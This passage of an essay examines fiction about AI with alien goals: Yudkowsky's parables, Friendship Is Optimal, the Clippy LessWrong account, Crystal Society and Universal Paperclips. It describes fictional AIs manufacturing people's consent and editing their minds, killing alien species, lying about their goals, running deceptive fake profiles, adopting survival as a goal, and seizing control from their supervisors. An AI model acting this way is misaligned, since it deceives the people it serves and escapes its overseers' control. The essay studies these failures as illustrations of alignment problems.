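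The parable doesn't show that the second claim is false. A realist could answer that any mind that truly understood what agony is like would have a reason to prevent it, and that nothing about the number 23 is like agony. Yudkowsky picked a value that gives outsiders no such reason, so we can't learn from his parable whether some other value might. One reader who thought there might be an objective basis for morality still agreed with the parable, because that reader had never believed that every mind would be able to find it.

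The Heap Relativists in the parable aren't entirely right either. They are right to worry about AI, but mistaken in claiming that opinions about heaps have just drifted at random over the centuries, because the Pebblesorters were wrong about 91 and corrected themselves. This fits a distinction drawn by a commenter called Yvain, that questions within a moral system can have right answers, as "Is this number prime?" does, even if nothing forces a species to adopt that system instead of another.

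Another commenter doubted that humans have a hidden rule. If they don't, moral disagreements aren't like mistakes in arithmetic, and philosophers can't settle them as they might settle a dispute over pebble heaps. This is a gap in the parable, but it isn't a reason to trust a superintelligence to turn out good. If humans don't share values with one another, there is less reason to expect a machine to share them.

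*Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a LessWrong question from February 2026, asks whether a sentient being could have one terminal value that never changes, given that people's values shift all the time. Readers voted it down, and one told the author that it mixed too many claims together to be worth answering. People can drop a hobby because they have other, competing desires to judge it by, but Biko's AI has only one desire.

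Many readers liked the parable more than the essays around it. One said that it hit "far more strongly" than Yudkowsky's previous posts on the subject. Another claimed to have felt "genuine horror and revulsion" at the thought of an AI making heaps of 8. The comment may be half a joke, but it describes feeling an alien's emotions, which Yudkowsky had said in *Humans in Funny Suits* that readers can't do. The parable later appeared in a Finnish book and as an animated film.

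### Babyeaters and Superhappies

*Three Worlds Collide* is set in a future where AI never worked, so it contains no dangerous machine. A human ship investigates an exploding star and meets two alien ships that came for the same reason. Yudkowsky says he wrote the story partly to illustrate naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral claims are about without appealing to anything outside the natural world.

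The first aliens are crystalline creatures. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew learns that each parent may have a hundred children and that the adults eat all but about one in a hundred. The children can talk, and they scream as they die. Their parents love them and consider overcoming that love the noblest thing a person can do. The adults have the technology to have just one child each but have chosen not to use it. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol.

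The ship's psychologist traces this to the Babyeaters' ancestors, who had hundreds of young at a time, as fish do. They became farmers when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept all the tribe's children in a shared pen, but they couldn't grow enough food for them. No parent gained by having fewer children, because the more they put in the pen, the more of their own were likely to survive. But the tribe did better when the adults ate most of the children and looked after the rest properly, so it punished anyone who hid a child or spared their own. The species' sense of honor and friendship evolved from the emotions that enforced the killing.

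One reader thought this was bad biology, since parents could much more simply feed only their own young. Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the plot and had worked backwards to an explanation. Even so, his story explains how the aliens got their goal in far more detail than most paperclip stories do. Evolution favored whatever produced more surviving young, and the Babyeaters ended up valuing the killing itself, though nobody had designed them to be cruel.

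The Babyeaters assume that anyone decent eats babies. When the humans don't open fire, the Babyeaters take this as proof that humans eat babies too. Most of the aliens in Babyeater science fiction eat their own children, because the writers wanted characters that readers could empathize with. These aliens are the Babyeaters' equivalent of humans in funny suits. In some stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species could become intelligent and cooperative any other way, which repeats the Pebblesorters' mistake. A few rarer stories feature monsters that let their children live. These monsters breed like bacteria, fight one another like rats and hate all beauty, and the heroes have to exterminate them.

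One of the crew asks whether humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, doubts it. The psychologist adds that success might be worse. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to see themselves as humans see them, they would hunt one another down until none were left.

The third species, the Superhappies, look like tangles of writhing blobs. The same chemistry carries their genes and their thoughts, so they have always communicated through sex. They feel what others feel, and they have removed suffering from their own lives. When they learn about the Babyeater children, most of their crew become too distressed to work. Akon, the human commander, is slightly ashamed that his own crew only cried.

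The Superhappies then turn to humans, who still let their children suffer pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. Because the Superhappies share the feelings of others, they feel this too, and they promise to answer any child who calls for the pain to stop, even if it takes 65,536 ships. Humans who think a little suffering is part of growing up must look to the Superhappies much as the Babyeaters look to humans.

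### Two endings

The Superhappies propose to change all three species. Humans would stop suffering, and the Babyeaters would stop making their children suffer. In return, humans and Superhappies would start eating babies that had never been conscious, and the Superhappies would learn to make art and jokes. The Babyeaters refuse, but the Superhappies are strong enough to change them anyway, and Akon agrees to the proposal.

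Yudkowsky wrote two endings and let his readers affect which would be the "True Ending", a term he borrowed from visual novels, a kind of illustrated story game. At the end of the fifth chapter, he gave them until the next day to think of a way out that he had in mind. If they didn't find it, the true ending would be the one in which humanity goes along with the plan.

They found it, so the ending in which humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain, summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, became only the "Normal Ending". In the True Ending, the Confessor knocks Akon out, because Akon is honest and would keep his word, and takes command. He returns to the human colony of Huygens, which lies on the only known route between the aliens and Earth. The crew makes Huygens's star explode to close the route, although fifteen billion people live there and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth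 of the children. Just before the end, the ship's pilot shouts, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The rest of humanity stays as it was, and the Superhappies are still free to reform the Babyeaters.

Many readers would rather have taken the deal. All The Tropes' wiki essay *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* lists this among the most common reactions to the story, and treats it as a failure to convey what Yudkowsky intended. Some readers pointed out that people already change a lot between the ages of 5 and 25, and suspected that wanting to stay exactly as we are is mostly a bias towards what we are used to. Others thought the Superhappies would eventually find another way to Earth, so the fifteen billion deaths would have achieved nothing. One reader opposed the deal as absurdly one-sided, because humans would give up their identity in return for some alien art and jokes.

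### What horror and temptation add

Baby-eating horrifies readers in a way that paperclips do not. The novelist Peter Watts wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the chapters were still coming out, and he noticed that the crew finds it surprisingly hard to say why eating babies is wrong. Readers have the same difficulty, even though they are as certain that the Babyeaters are wrong as the Babyeaters are that humans are. They don't feel this way about a paperclip maximizer, which has no opinion about whether humans are wicked.

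The drawback is that readers start arguing about human affairs. In the comments, one reader argued against a war on the Babyeaters by pointing out that countries typically don't go to war over female circumcision, and have good reason not to. Another compared the Babyeaters' children with the starving children we don't save when we buy ice cream. Both comparisons are worth discussing, but they are about how humans should treat one another, and readers can discuss them at length without thinking about how a mind might come to have different values.

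The Superhappies are more unusual, because their goals can tempt readers. The reader Michael Vassar thought this spoiled the story's symmetry, because humans can see the Superhappies' values as a better version of their own, while nothing about human values attracts the Babyeaters. Another reader replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but think eating children matters more, just as humans might think staying human matters more than ending pain. Vassar seems to be right at least about the effect on readers, since none of them asked to join the Babyeaters.

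By making an alien goal tempting, an author can show that a goal can be good in itself and still leave out most of what people care about. It is obvious what is missing from a universe of paperclips, but with the Superhappies, readers have to work out for themselves what people would lose along with pain, and many decided that they wouldn't miss it. Yudkowsky said he meant the aliens to be as nice as possible while still being opposed to human values. He noticed that some readers had come round to the Superhappies' side, and wondered how that would turn out in real life.

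One reader told Yudkowsky that the Superhappies had won the argument because being modified didn't seem bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people. Regular readers already knew his view that a future missing a few human values could lose almost everything worth having, because he had posted the essay *Value Is Fragile* the day before the first chapter. But the essay wasn't part of the story. The reader suggested adding a second part to the Normal Ending to follow the changed humans and show what had gone wrong.

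## Friendship Is Optimal: an AI whose goal is almost right

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a *My Little Pony* fan fiction novella from late 2012 by a LessWrong user called Iceman, follows humans into their new lives as ponies. An AI built to run an online game persuades nearly everyone on Earth to give up their bodies and live inside a computer, and most of them are happy there. It also takes the rest of the universe apart to build more computers. In his launch note, which LessWrong lists below his 2016 post *Politics Is Upstream of AI*, Iceman described the novella as a story about an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies" and thanked the LessWrong readers who had helped him edit it. According to the novella's page on TV Tropes, a fan wiki about storytelling devices, he wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety.

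### Why ponies

In the novella, the toy company Hasbro notices that its cartoon for young girls has attracted many adult fans. To sell to them, it commissions an online game, *Equestria Online*, from Hofvarpnir Studios. The Hasbro executive thinks the game will be novel because it isn't about killing everything in sight.

Hofvarpnir's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. Her team shut down Loki, the AI in her previous game, when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She worries that a badly programmed AI will destroy humanity, and her own research is online for other people to use. So she uses Hasbro's contract to build a safe one first. She models it on Princess Celestia, a character from the cartoon, and fans of the novella call it CelestAI.

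Every word of the goal has a reason behind it, even though the goal sounds as silly as making paperclips. Hanna wants an AI that gives people what they care about and isn't malicious, friendship is the theme of the cartoon, and Hasbro is paying for ponies. These reasons answer the objection that nobody would build such an AI. Although no company would order a superintelligence to make endless paperclips, one might well release an AI that has to stay on brand.

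TV Tropes accuses Hanna of tunnel vision, because she is rich enough to develop any AI she likes without Hasbro's ponies. It also finds hints that she knows roughly what will happen and chooses it because somebody else's AI would be worse. If so, the ponies are more a compromise she accepted to finish her AI first than a mistake.

### What "satisfy values" allows

CelestAI tries to give people whatever they care about, which may not be pleasure. David, a lonely young man, becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks. CelestAI edits his mind so that he can use his new body at once, but he has to learn magic from scratch, probably because he values working things out for himself. Lars, who cares mostly about money and status, becomes a pony called Hoppy Times and spends his days drinking and having sex. CelestAI doesn't judge either of them. She will make people more intelligent if that would satisfy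 their values, and she lets a few people die when they ask to and she is convinced that dying would satisfy their values.

Another AI in the story shows how much worse the goal could have been. A depressed programmer accidentally creates a machine that would use a disease to force every human face into something like a smile, and CelestAI destroys it just before it releases the disease. The machine resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hanna avoids this mistake by not trying to list what makes people happy. She gives CelestAI a goal that refers to people's values and leaves it to find out what those are.

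But "satisfy values" doesn't say how much satisfaction is enough. Suppose that a year on Earth satisfies a man's values by 10 points, and a year in Equestria, the ponies' country, by 50. If he has 40 years to live and CelestAI leaves him alone, his total will be

40 × 10 = 400 points.

In Equestria he would reach 400 points in eight years, and Equestria lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Even a miserable year on Earth would be a very small loss by comparison, so CelestAI has a reason to make his life worse if that would persuade him to leave sooner. She also has a reason to keep acquiring matter, because a larger computer can run Equestria faster and for longer. A paperclip maximizer would try to acquire the same matter, but it would do nothing for the man.

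### What "through friendship and ponies" rules out

Many of the first people to upload, as the characters call moving into the computer, are terminally ill. Another, Rachel, runs away from an abusive mother and becomes a pegasus named Almond Tart. They are all better off in Equestria. But CelestAI has no reason to cure the patients and send them home, or to find Rachel a kinder family, because her goal only counts satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". She keeps having to correct herself in conversation by adding that phrase, a running joke that also shows readers exactly what she is offering.

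When someone's values don't fit the cartoon, CelestAI changes either the person or Equestria. She alters uploaded people's minds so that they find ponies attractive. Ponies are vegetarian, so she grows plants that taste like meat for anyone who misses it.

The "friendship" part of CelestAI's goal has stranger consequences than the "ponies" part. The essay *Varieties of Doom* describes a problem with living alongside a machine that is better than people at everything: they might feel inferior, and also lonely, since everyone else would rather spend time with the machine. The essay calls the novella "quasi-utopian" and credits it with a solution. CelestAI has to work through friendship, so she creates a circle of friends for each person, and these friends are people in their own right.

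Each uploaded human, or small group of humans, lives in a "shard", a version of Equestria designed around them. David's has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has closer to a hundred. While David was still playing the game from outside, he met a shy pony called Butterscotch and stood up for her against a bully. When he uploads, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying from her past. David's human friend James runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then.

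According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI values the ponies she creates as much as she values humans, and the ponies are content with their lives. But CelestAI designed them to suit somebody else, and people usually want friends who could have chosen not to like them. Hanna's goal doesn't specify whether that matters, and CelestAI would presumably say it matters as much as David thinks it does.

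### Who counts as human

Hanna has given CelestAI a definition of "human" that seems to depend on how a brain is organized. A definition based on DNA or on having two legs would have failed at once, because the players would have stopped being human when they became ponies. Hanna's definition is loose enough to include a six-limbed species that CelestAI finds in a distant galaxy. CelestAI admits that most people wouldn't call these creatures human, but she persuades them to upload too.

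CelestAI treats everything else as raw material. Shortly after the last human on Earth dies, she starts converting the planet and every animal and plant on it into computing machinery. She moves on to the rest of the Milky Way and sends copies of herself to other galaxies, where she wipes out intelligent species that don't meet the definition. Hanna forgot to consider these species when she wrote the limits on CelestAI's behavior, so CelestAI gives their values no weight. They fare no better with CelestAI than they would with a paperclip maximizer. The ponies inside the computer will probably never know about this.

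Hanna could have saved these aliens by broadening the definition, but then CelestAI would have wanted to turn them into ponies. The six-limbed species ends up in Equestria because of a Hasbro licensing deal on Earth that it presumably knows nothing about. Repairing the goal therefore requires changing more than one clause at a time.

### What counts as consent

Hanna also requires CelestAI to get people's consent before uploading them or altering their minds. This restriction is real, because CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth and he dies a human.

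But the rule only requires people to say the right words. They don't have to be sober or understand what they are agreeing to, and CelestAI is free to arrange the events that lead up to their agreement. When Lars complains that this amounts to coercion, she replies that it doesn't under her definition. She rarely lies outright, because people might stop trusting her.

Lars has a terrible first month as a pony. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't set things up so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him until he realizes that she has. Lars now wants the change and agrees to it, so CelestAI has kept to the rule requiring his consent, even though she decided in advance what he would say.

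The rule also fails without any trickery. CelestAI asks people one at a time, but each person who leaves makes life harder for those who stay. People with essential, unpleasant jobs have good reason to go, and civilization slowly falls apart without them. Someone who turned down Equestria in the first year might accept a few years later because there is nothing left to stay for. Everyone who leaves has consented, but people never decide together whether humanity should end.

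### How this differs from paperclips

CelestAI does exactly what Hanna wrote, so the story is about an outer alignment failure, like the familiar version of the paperclip factory. It is also about goal specification in the most literal sense, because Hanna chose the words of the goal. But while a paperclip maximizer's goal leaves out everything people care about, CelestAI's includes nearly everything they want for themselves, and readers have to look for what is missing.

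This makes it easier to learn about goals from CelestAI. Readers can change one clause of her goal and work out how the story would have gone, whereas changing paperclips to stamps makes no difference to the plot of a paperclip story. Swapping the ponies for elves would also make little difference to CelestAI's story, because most of the harm comes from "human" and "consent", sensible words that few people designing a product would think to question.

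The drawback is that readers may conclude that writing the goal more carefully would have been enough. A post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the Eldraeverse, another science fiction setting, jokes that the setting's superintelligence would happily satisfy your values through friendship and ponies, with "rather tighter consent rules" and some ethical constraints. Such rules and constraints would help, but not against the kind of failure Yudkowsky says he had in mind, in which the machine never adopts its makers' goal.

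Iceman doesn't find that kind of failure plausible, though he is still proud of the novella. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a blog post written eleven years after the novella, he argues against what he calls "the MIRI narrative" and recommends two essays by Quintin Pope, one of them a set of objections to Yudkowsky. He sees no realistic reason to think that stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small corrections to the whole network, would produce an "inner homunculus" with goals of its own. He asks whether anybody looking at the method would have come up with the idea if Yudkowsky and others had never popularized worries about alignment.

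His question is a fair challenge to people who treat inner alignment failure as the default. It doesn't settle the matter, since the AI that cared about smiles also did well in training. Even if Iceman is right about training, Hanna's mistake would still be possible, because a method that gave an AI exactly the goal its makers chose would also give it any mistakes in that goal.

### Heaven or catastrophe

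Iceman seems to have meant the ending as a disaster. TV Tropes lists the story under "Downer Ending" and "Cosmic Horror Story", and adds that readers sometimes miss the message because Equestria looks like a utopia. Its page of audience reactions, *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, reports that some people "needed it explained to them" that the story wasn't wish fulfillment.

Many readers were in this position. The essayist Gwern, who later alluded to CelestAI in an AI story of his own, writes in *MLP* that his impression is that readers split evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. The reaction he calls typical fits neither camp: "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today".

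A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Tentative Dialogue with a Friendly Boxed Super AGI* gives the case for calling the ending a utopia. It preserves a lot of what is valuable in the world, and many people seem satisfied with it. The commenter would choose CelestAI's world over ours, but denies that it is the best possible one. The commenter suspects that people disagree because they define "utopia" differently, and recommends dropping the word.

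The Eldraeverse post compares CelestAI with other AIs that people might have built, and concludes that humans in the story got "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because most of them still exist as recognizable minds and have their values satisfied. The post treats their luck as a reason for strict rules about who may build such machines.

These readers could agree about everything that happens in the story and still judge the ending differently, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Someone who prefers Equestria to the present may understand that Hanna made a mistake, so liking the ending is poor evidence that a reader missed the warning. A better test would be whether the reader can say what was wrong with the goal.

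The aliens are the hardest part of the story for its admirers to defend. Anyone who calls the ending good because so many people are satisfied is counting much as CelestAI does, by leaving out everybody she killed. Iceman's choice of viewpoint makes them easy to leave out. The novella follows characters like David and Lars, so readers know David's girlfriend by name but know little about the dead civilizations. A reader who comes away happy for David may have understood CelestAI's goal without noticing that it contains a definition of "human".

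Iceman let other people write stories in the same setting, and some of them treated CelestAI's goal as something a decent person could serve and still not want. In *Always Say No*, by Defoloce, most of humanity has already uploaded. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI recruits a former American soldier named Greg to reach people who are willing to upload but need help. Greg helps them but keeps refusing to upload himself. Another story is titled *Caelum Est Conterrens*, rough Latin for "heaven is terrifying".

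## Letting the alien goal speak: the Clippy account and Crystal Society

In the early 2010s, a LessWrong member claimed to be a paperclip maximizer. The account was called Clippy, like the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office, and its author stayed anonymous. Readers could question Clippy directly, whereas CelestAI and the Superhappies explain themselves to other characters.

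LessWrong's old wiki describes Clippy as a "non-FOOMed" paperclip maximizer, meaning one that hasn't had a sudden runaway gain in intelligence. A superintelligence with this goal would have little reason to discuss it with anyone. A machine of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them, and it would need people's help with most of this.

Clippy set out its position on its user page, *User:Clippy*, where it denied being human or a joke. It counted something as a paperclip only if it was an "inwardly-thrice-bent metal wire" that could hold several sheets of paper together without damaging them. Without a minimum size, it explained, a lump of metal could be divided into infinitely many paperclips. The molecular paperclips that Yudkowsky had in mind would not have qualified. When a reader asked about time, Clippy said it cared most about how many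 paperclips would exist in the far future, once the number had stopped changing. It preferred a paperclip it could move to its "safe zone" today to one it expected to move there in ten years, but only because something might go wrong in between.

### A lodger with a deposit

In a post titled *Help me transition to human society*, Clippy asked for a cheap place to live and a job. It had a humanoid robot that looked like a stocky man of about 24 to 35 and could pass for human if nobody looked too closely. It preferred to live with someone who knew it from LessWrong, which would give it "street cred".

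One reader asked whether the robot would leave the cooking utensils behind when it moved out, whether it did chores, and how it would behave around a cat. Clippy offered a cash deposit equal to the replacement cost of every metal object it might be tempted to convert. It said it would pay for its food and do housework. It also said it understood feline biology and psychology, and would maintain the cat's value as it would an artefact's.

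Apart from the remark about the cat, Clippy talks here as a considerate lodger might. But while most lodgers leave the saucepans alone because they belong to someone else, Clippy would do so because they would make only a trivial number of paperclips and taking them would drive away the few humans willing to help. Another reader offered Clippy an engineering job at a factory that melts down paperclips to make cars.

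Somebody then asked why anyone should help with a project whose long-term goal was apparently to turn the earth into paperclips. Clippy answered, "Symmetry," and explained that if you refuse to help beings whose values differ from yours, they have the same reason to refuse you, and you lose the support of everyone who differs from you even slightly. The argument is reasonable between parties who need each other, but much weaker when, as in the question, one of them may eventually need nobody.

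### "I won't turn you into paperclips"

Clippy also took an interest in Bitcoin, because whenever it asked humans how to make money, they told it that literally making money was not allowed. In the discussion, the cryptographer Wei Dai, whose earlier idea Bitcoin's creator had credited, asked how humans could know that Clippy wouldn't turn them all into paperclips once it had enough power. Clippy said it wouldn't, but when someone asked why not, it clarified that it would be willing to if they wanted.

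Readers kept asking, and Clippy accused them of racism. One asked whether the supposedly racist belief was simply accurate, since paperclips were Clippy's only terminal value. Clippy replied that it didn't go around the internet claiming that human males would raid its safe zone if this helped them find a mate, and called the reader a bigot. The paperclip maximizer in the thought experiment has no grievance against humanity, but a maximizer that can talk can claim to have one whenever that is useful.

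A user called Kevin had at first thought it ridiculous that everyone was playing along nicely with an agent that would prefer to turn them all into paperclips. He said he would change his mind if Clippy did something as friendly as giving him $50,000, in return for which he would make 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips fifty years later. That is about one sixty-thousandth of the mass of the Earth, and Clippy would be getting

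100,000,000,000,000,000,000 kg ÷ $50,000 = 2,000,000,000,000,000 kg per dollar.

Kevin later announced that Clippy had paid the first $1,000 and that he now thought cooperation worthwhile. The bargain could please both sides because they wanted such different things. Another commenter observed that movie villains tend to be unable to cooperate, in addition to having bad aims, and saw no good reason why an agent with Clippy's preferences couldn't cooperate with humans as well as humans do with one another. But Kevin was also counting on humans being far more powerful than Clippy in fifty years. If he was wrong, Clippy would have no need to wait for delivery. Other readers doubted that any money had changed hands, and some suspected that Kevin was writing Clippy's comments himself.

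### Why would it tell anyone?

One reader pointed out that if Clippy really wanted paperclips, it ought to stop telling people that it was a paperclip maximizer. Another suggested that it could run a second account that posed as a human and see which approach produced more paperclips. Somebody added that perhaps its programmers had made it pursue its goal only through honest communication.

A realistic paperclip maximizer would lie about its goal whenever lying helped. This is a problem for any writer who gives one a voice, because a character that lies about its goal can't explain it to the audience. Clippy's author made it candid, and therefore more trustworthy than a real paperclip maximizer would have reason to be.

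The comic short story "Axiom Chains", which a LessWrong user posted in 2011, draws on the same joke. A programmer has built a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. He wakes in darkness to a voice mocking him for thinking that axioms could bind a god. He protests that he coded its goal and proved the design correct. When he asks whether it is God, it laughs and says, "I am Clippy."

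In the comments, a reader asked how talking to the man helped Clippy make paperclips. The answer was that Clippy was spending a tiny amount of resources to encourage fan fiction about itself, so that slightly more worlds would end up with a paperclip maximizer instead of a machine with some other arbitrary goal. Another reader asked whether this was Clippy's origin story and was told that Clippy has no "origin". The LessWrong account said little more, only that its creators were long gone by the time it could examine its own code. Readers could learn from Clippy how a machine with a strange goal might reason, but not how it might have acquired that goal. Gwern later borrowed the name for the AI in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022).

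### A well-loved celebrity

The goal makes sense from Clippy's point of view. In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's archive of the account, Clippy explains why it wouldn't tamper with its sensors to make them report more paperclips. It wants there to be paperclips, so a report it knows to be false is worth less to it. When asked what stops it from murdering someone it dislikes, Clippy says the person might still be able to improve paperclip production.

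The reader who had asked about murder was happy to get a reply from "one of the most well-loved LW celebrities". The reader asked what would happen if Clippy killed someone and then found out that the victim had been planning to make paperclips. The reader thought that Clippy had emotions much as humans do, because discovering that it had made fewer paperclips was no different from regret. The reader also promised to take most of the paperclips from the supply room at work so that the employer would have to buy more.

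Clippy thanked the reader for this and wrote, "you're a good human." It said that after such a killing it would review its reasoning, and would change it if doing so would prevent similar killings without giving up a disproportionate number of paperclips. People also try to learn from terrible mistakes, but Clippy would consider the killing a mistake only because it wasted a useful human. The reader had asked about regret, and Clippy replied so politely that it would be easy to miss that it was talking about efficiency.

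Some users objected to the account. Under the housing post, one called Clippy a troll and another called it obnoxious, though its defenders pointed to the more than 2,000 points it had received from readers' votes. A third thought that Yudkowsky would have written a paperclip maximizer less similar to average human psychology. The user wedrifid accused Clippy of secretly running other accounts and lying about it, and asked everyone to vote down whatever it posted. Readers had recommended similar deception as a sensible strategy for a paperclip maximizer, but wedrifid would not accept it from the account's human author.

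### A narrator who wants to be known

The narrator of *Crystal Society* (2016), a novel by the AI researcher Max Harms, has a better reason to talk. Face is one of several minds that share a robot called Socrates, and it wants to know humans and be known by them. Face wants every human to love, fear and admire it, and to think about it as much as it thinks about them. Harms, who belongs to the rationalist community, released the book free online, and a Spanish translation, *Sociedad* (Harms, 2021), is also free.

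The prologue addresses readers as prisoners in a false world and urges them to free themselves so they can come to know the speaker. Because readers are human, telling them the story helps Face get what it wants, and so does any fondness they develop for Face. The novel therefore doesn't need to give Face an improbable habit of honesty, like Clippy's, to explain why it confides in anyone.

Dream, the mind that gives Face its name, wants to be clever and doesn't care whether anyone notices. If asked to add two and two, it would avoid saying "four" if it could. Vista wants to perceive the whole universe in perfect detail and from every point of view. According to readers' summaries on the Goodreads page for *Crystal Society*, Wiki wants knowledge, Safety wants to protect the robot and the minds inside it, and Growth wants more skills and power. Heart is generally well disposed towards humans.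 The scientists also added a silent mind to stop the others from ganging up to delete an unpopular sibling.

Power and safety would be only instrumental goals for a paperclip maximizer, but Growth and Safety want them for their own sake.

The AI's existing minds created Face because the scientists had been talking about destroying the AI, and those minds didn't understand humans or care about them enough to win them over. Face's terminal goal is only an instrumental goal for its siblings. One Goodreads reviewer thought they had specified it badly, since aliens are already orbiting the Earth in the novel and Face could have been made to care about other intelligent life as well as humans. The same reviewer asked why Wiki dislikes lies, since telling a lie doesn't stop you from knowing things. The reviewer was testing each goal against the job it was supposed to do, which is hard to do when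 a story opens with a machine that already wants paperclips.

Face also has to work out why it should mind dying. It has no inherited urge to survive, and would be content to be dead if it could go on knowing people and being known. Since it can't, it decides that it has to stay alive. HAL would simply have been afraid in this scene, but Face reasons its way to survival as an instrumental goal, and readers can follow how the goal forms.

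### Vista helps a newborn to see

When Face wakes, it can reason and can access its siblings' memories, but it can't make sense of what the robot's cameras show. It sees a desk only as lines, colors and patches of light. Face is close to despair when Vista tells it that the confusion will pass. She says it will be able to roughly make out humans in five to eight minutes, and that she will guide it until then. She starts picking out a human shape and labeling the parts.

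This looks like an older sister comforting a frightened child. Then Face notices that some of its "strength" is moving to Vista. Strength is a currency the minds use to share the robot. A mind with a lot of it can take control of the body even if the others object, but it gradually loses strength to the minds it pushed aside. When one mind helps another towards its goal, some strength also moves automatically from the mind that was helped to the helper. Harms compares this to gratitude. The minds can also lend strength or trade it for information.

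Face searches their shared memory and confirms its suspicion about Vista. The two don't care about each other, but Vista is helping because she wants strength to spend on her own goal and because Face may be able to protect them all from the scientists.

With Vista's help, Face learns to see as well as it would have if she loved it. An onlooker who saw only her actions could not tell whether she helped out of love or for what Face could offer in return. A first-person narrator can show readers both the kind act and the reason for it. The reason matters because it determines when the kindness will stop, and Vista would have no reason to help Face if it had nothing to offer.

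### Sympathetic sociopaths

Reviewers on Goodreads often praised Crystal Society for making its minds both strange and likable. An early review described them as "essentially sociopathic subagents that still came across as surprisingly sympathetic". A neuroscientist found them foreign enough to be believable as AIs and familiar enough to identify with. Another reader had expected either a human in disguise or something nobody could understand, and thought Harms had avoided both.

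Others thought he had made the minds too human. One found their interactions "maybe a bit too relatable" to show what a real AI would be like. Another almost gave up a quarter of the way through because some of the themes seemed too anthropomorphic. A third did give up, and dismissed the book as a knockoff of *Inside Out* with more teenage angst. Two reviewers who liked the novel also compared it to *Inside Out*, a Pixar film about the emotions in a young girl's head. Readers also applied the book to themselves. One decided that people with a strong "Face" might be the ones who care most about their social standing, and another couldn't help thinking about how her own brain worked.

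These are mostly people who chose to read a long novel about AI, so they may be unusually willing to sympathize with one. It is still significant that several of them understood the machine by comparing it with a human mind. Harms warns them against this, but also gives them a human comparison. When Face discovers that the scientists are studying it, it says that its kind doesn't feel happiness as humans do, but that a human in its place would be grinning and dancing. Readers can remember this nearest human equivalent more easily than the warning that it isn't quite right.

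Face's goal makes this more likely, because most people also want to be admired, though Face has nothing else to keep that ambition in check. People are less tolerant of it in one another. When a LessWrong member announced the novel in *AI Fiction: Crystal Society*, a commenter suspected him of playing a role to be liked and farm reputation. The poster said he was just excited about the book.

One Goodreads reviewer was much more forgiving of Face. Once it has access to the internet, Face creates dozens of dating profiles and hires actors to play their owners on voice and video calls. The reviewer calls this "kind of monstrous" but says that Face only wants to help people feel fulfilled and that its intentions are misguided, not evil. In the opening chapter, however, Face's goal is for people to know and adore it, not for them to be fulfilled. Making lonely people happy would be a good way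 to win their love, just as helping Face was a good way for Vista to earn strength. The reviewer, who admitted to rooting for the AI throughout, may have mistaken a means to Face's goal for the goal itself.

A familiar goal can't fully explain why readers grow fond of a character, because they also grew fond of Clippy, whose goal is worthless to them. Both characters patiently explain themselves and respond to what humans say. People usually take this as a sign of goodwill, and a machine that needs their help has good reason to encourage that impression.

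Many reviewers of *Crystal Society* preferred the first half, which focuses on the minds bargaining with one another. The second half is more about the AI's overall plans, and the reviewer who had found the minds surprisingly sympathetic thought its plot was not very different from "a million other sci-fi works". Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this similarity. Harms's minds are most distinctive when they explain what they want, which is also when readers are most likely to start liking them. The browser game *Universal Paperclips* avoids this problem by having no such narrator and letting the player make the machine's decisions.

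## Universal Paperclips: the player as the machine

*Universal Paperclips* opens on an almost empty white page with a button marked "Make Paperclip", which makes one paperclip per click. The player is the AI, although at first the screen looks more like a small company's accounts. Frank Lantz, director of the Game Center at New York University, started the game as a weekend project to teach himself to program in JavaScript. He spent nine months on it and released it free on 9 October 2017. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end.

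The game is a "clicker", a genre in which players collect a currency, spend it on ways to collect more, and often leave the game running while the total climbs. Lantz chose the genre before the subject. In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, he says that clickers appealed to him partly because many people think they are too simple to be interesting, and that paperclips seemed a perfect fit as soon as he thought of them.

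### From one paperclip to 30 septendecillion

In the first stage, the player runs a business selling the AI's paperclips, buying wire and spending the income on marketing and on machines that make clips without clicking. A Vice essay by someone who played to the end describes some mistakes a player can make. A player who runs out of both wire and money has to beg the human supervisors for cash. Raising demand beyond what the machines can supply causes shortages and reduces income.

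The supervisors give the AI Trust as it makes more paperclips, which lets it add processors and memory. The AI can also earn Trust by solving climate change or bringing about world peace, but the player has no other use for these achievements. Customers appear only as a percentage measuring demand, and the game doesn't show the world they live in. The Vice essayist wonders what a world with 30,000% demand for paperclips would look like, and whether people there live in paperclip houses or have paperclip religions.

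The second stage begins when the AI has enough money and influence to take control of the planet from its supervisors. Money and customers vanish from the screen. The player builds drones to gather matter and make wire, factories to turn the wire into paperclips, and power plants to run everything. The drones are consuming the Earth and everyone on it, but the game shows the player only quantities of matter.

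When the AI has used up the Earth, it sends out probes that copy themselves and convert whatever they find. The screen shows the percentage of the universe they have explored. The Vice essayist's friend had been looking at "0.000000000000%" for a long time when the number suddenly rose. Over the next few hours it reached 1% and then 20%.

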